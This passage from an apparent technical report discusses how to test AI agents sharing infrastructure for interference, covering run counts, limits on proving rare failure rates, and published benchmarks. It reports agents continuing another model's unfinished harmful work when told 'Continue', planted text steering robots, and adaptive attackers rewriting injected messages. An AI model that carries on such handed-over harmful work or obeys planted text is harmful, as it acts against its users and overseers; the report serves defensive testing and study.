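7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,140 runs.

| Error rate alone | Error rate with neighbour | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
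| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 11,700 |

Comparing four arms with the baseline creates four chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent false-alarm rate among the four comparisons raises the requirement for the 2-to-4 percent case to about 1,620 runs per arm, or 8,100 in all, including the baseline.

Failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. If two arms of 1,140 runs each both had an error rate of 2 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 1.1 percentage points either way. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how much interference they can tolerate, then run enough tests to rule out anything larger.

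The choice of tasks matters as much as the number of runs. If the engineers run 50 tasks 23 times each, they have 1,150 runs but have learned about only 50 tasks. A rise in the failure rate from 2 to 4 percent could mean that one more task now fails every time, so they should also examine each task separately.

### Existing tests that vary the neighbour

The closest published match is the experiment by Yang and colleagues, who ran tasks with and without an earlier user's entry in shared memory. They kept only tasks that the agent had completed correctly without the entry, which made new errors easy to see but could hide any improvement. Their design allowed at most 306 runs with the entry present, which is enough to measure carry-over rates near 60 percent but far too few to detect a rise from 2 to 4 percent.

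In each of RogueHandoff-20's 20 scenarios, an agent receives either a legitimate task or one of two hostile inputs: a direct malicious request, or another model's unfinished harmful work with the instruction "Continue". Wu and colleagues tested four model set-ups that could take over the work in its original form. The set-ups did harm in 0 to 5 percent of the legitimate tasks and 40 to 95 percent of the handovers. The handover rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than those for direct requests.

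The harmful work arrives openly as part of the agent's own history, so in the notation of the amended standard it belongs to *m*, not *n*. The benchmark therefore tests how well an agent handles bad input on an authorised channel, and a system could isolate its agents perfectly and still score badly. The low rates on legitimate tasks are also uncertain, since each scenario ran only once per condition. Even if 20 runs produce no harm, the true rate could be as high as 14 percent.

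Delay tests are further advanced. Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, require that a reply token that would take time *d* on a client's fair share of the hardware arrive within

*d* + δ,

whatever other clients do. Here δ is a tolerance that the operator chooses. This is bounded interference, with the bound set relative to the client's time in isolation. It applies only to clients that stay within their own share.

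When another client made heavy demands, an ordinary client waited 3.2 seconds for its first token under FairInference, Bali and colleagues' scheduler. Under SGLang, a widely used serving program, the wait was 66 times as long, or about three and a half minutes. Under two other schedulers designed to share capacity fairly, the waits were 28 and 32 times as long as under FairInference, because these schedulers equalise clients' throughput over long periods and can delay individual requests. The researchers used a performance model to estimate the times for the "absent" arm, in which the client ran alone, and did not measure them directly.

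Cheng and colleagues compared the model server alone with the same server beside each of eight ordinary programs. Nginx reduced the model server's output by 78.8 percent and the compression program 7zip by only 5.4 percent, so a test with one neighbour may not predict the effect of another. Ten runs per condition were enough to put the nginx figure between 78.5 and 79.0 percent, because the effect was large and steady. They also compared a protected server beside a neighbour with two baselines. Using the same protected server alone as the baseline isolates the interference, while using an unprotected server alone also includes any output lost to the protection itself.

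| Test | Neighbour's states | What it records | Main difference from the five-arm design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Absent, or an honest user with a conflicting convention | Answers and actions | No idle, faulty or hostile arm; no delay |
| Wu and colleagues | Absent, or the source of harmful unfinished work | Harmful actions | Varies an authorised message |
| *When Prompts Control Robots* | Reads planted text | Robots' actions | Compares shared and separate model calls; five runs per condition |
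| Bali and colleagues | Absent (modelled) or busy | Delay | Does not check what the model writes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Absent, or one of eight busy programs | Delay and output rate | The neighbours are not agents |
| Gupta and colleagues | Other users of the same system | Leaks in outputs, messages and memory | Measures disclosure, not changed behaviour |

None of these tests covers all five states, but together they supply most of the methods that a full test would need.

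### Failures too rare to test for

Tests are limited in the same way as a clean service record. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, so showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. At ten minutes each, those runs would take one copy of the agent about three weeks.

Supporting an interference rate below one in a million would take 3 million clean runs, or 57 years. A thousand copies running in parallel could finish in three weeks, but each would need its own server, because copies that share a server could interfere with each other. A thousand copies would need 57 years to support a rate below one in a billion.

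Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the same kind of calculation for aircraft. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. With 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. The exception is a system that rarely receives an input and can be tested quickly. A system with one input a day and tests lasting a tenth of a second would need only 1.3 years of testing, but flight controls process ten or more inputs every second.

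Prior evidence helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*),

which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. Even odds of a billion clean hours therefore require a billion clean hours first. A good development method does not close the gap. By a similar calculation, if the method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, the expected chance of success on the next is 11 in 12.

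Engineers also can't simply test two protections separately and multiply their failure rates. Two protections that each fail once in 100,000 runs will fail together once in 10 billion runs only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two filters built on the same language model could easily miss the same planted text.

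Aviation therefore relies on analysis and design constraints as well as tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. Fixed memory tables and proofs are meant to remove a path between partitions, not to measure how often something goes wrong on it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe evidence from good development practice as support for the probability that software is perfect, not for any particular failure rate. They also complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

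There is no single limit to what testing can show. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a universal limit. They note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but confidence then depends on whether the test bench and the program that judges the results are correct. That dependence is a serious problem for agents. When Kadadekar checked apparent changes in models' refusals by hand, most were scoring errors. If a scoring program cannot recognise some kind of failure, it will miss every instance, however many tests are run.

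The practical way to isolate the billing agent is to close as many interference paths as possible by design, for example by giving each agent its own memory store. The experiment can then test whether those paths are closed and measure the remaining interference, such as delay on the model server.

### When the model changes

After a model update, much of an interference test's result no longer applies. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a program. A clean record from before the change is therefore weak evidence about the new version. An FAA acceptance letter likewise covers only one exact version of a component.

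Operators can delay the problem by freezing the version. A company that runs a downloadable model can keep the model, harness and server software unchanged. A customer of a hosted service depends on the provider, which might keep the same model but change the server in a way that affects batching.

After an update, the company can repeat the experiment, which takes 8,100 runs for the full design above. Some earlier evidence remains valid. For example, if ordinary code gives each agent a separate memory store, a new model cannot merge the stores just by behaving differently. But the company has to replace results that depend on how the model responds to text. It also has to repeat the search for unlisted paths, since a more capable model may find one that its predecessor never tried.

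The company should also declare a usage domain. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability must be explicit. For the billing agent, the domain could list the model and server versions, the types of task, the maximum number of neighbours and the entries they may share. This shows when the old result no longer applies, though it does not extend that result to a new model.

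### When the neighbour adapts

A hostile neighbour is harder to test for, because the 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes a fixed failure rate. Three thousand clean runs against one planted message show little about the next message, because the attacker may have rewritten it after seeing the first one fail. Jing and colleagues report that many systems look safer in one-shot tests than they are in realistic sessions.

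Even a fixed rate can hide a large risk if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 percent.

The test should give the attacker a stated number of attempts and let it adapt between them. The engineers then measure the best attack's success rate in new runs, because the best of many attacks may have done well partly by luck. The result applies to attackers with similar skill and resources.

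Engineers can test a program on a multi-core processor alongside an interference generator, which is designed to be at least as disruptive as any program that might run beside it, instead of testing every possible combination. The same method could work for delays on a model server. It doesn't work for planted text, because nobody knows how to write a message at least as disruptive as every other possible message. Access controls that hold regardless of the text are a stronger defence than this kind of test.

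The company could instead exclude hostile neighbours from the usage domain, much as avionics partitioning focuses more on faults than attacks, but the exclusion would have to cover everything a neighbour reads. The support agent reads emails from strangers, and one of those emails could turn an honest neighbour hostile. The exclusion would therefore rule out the support agent's job.
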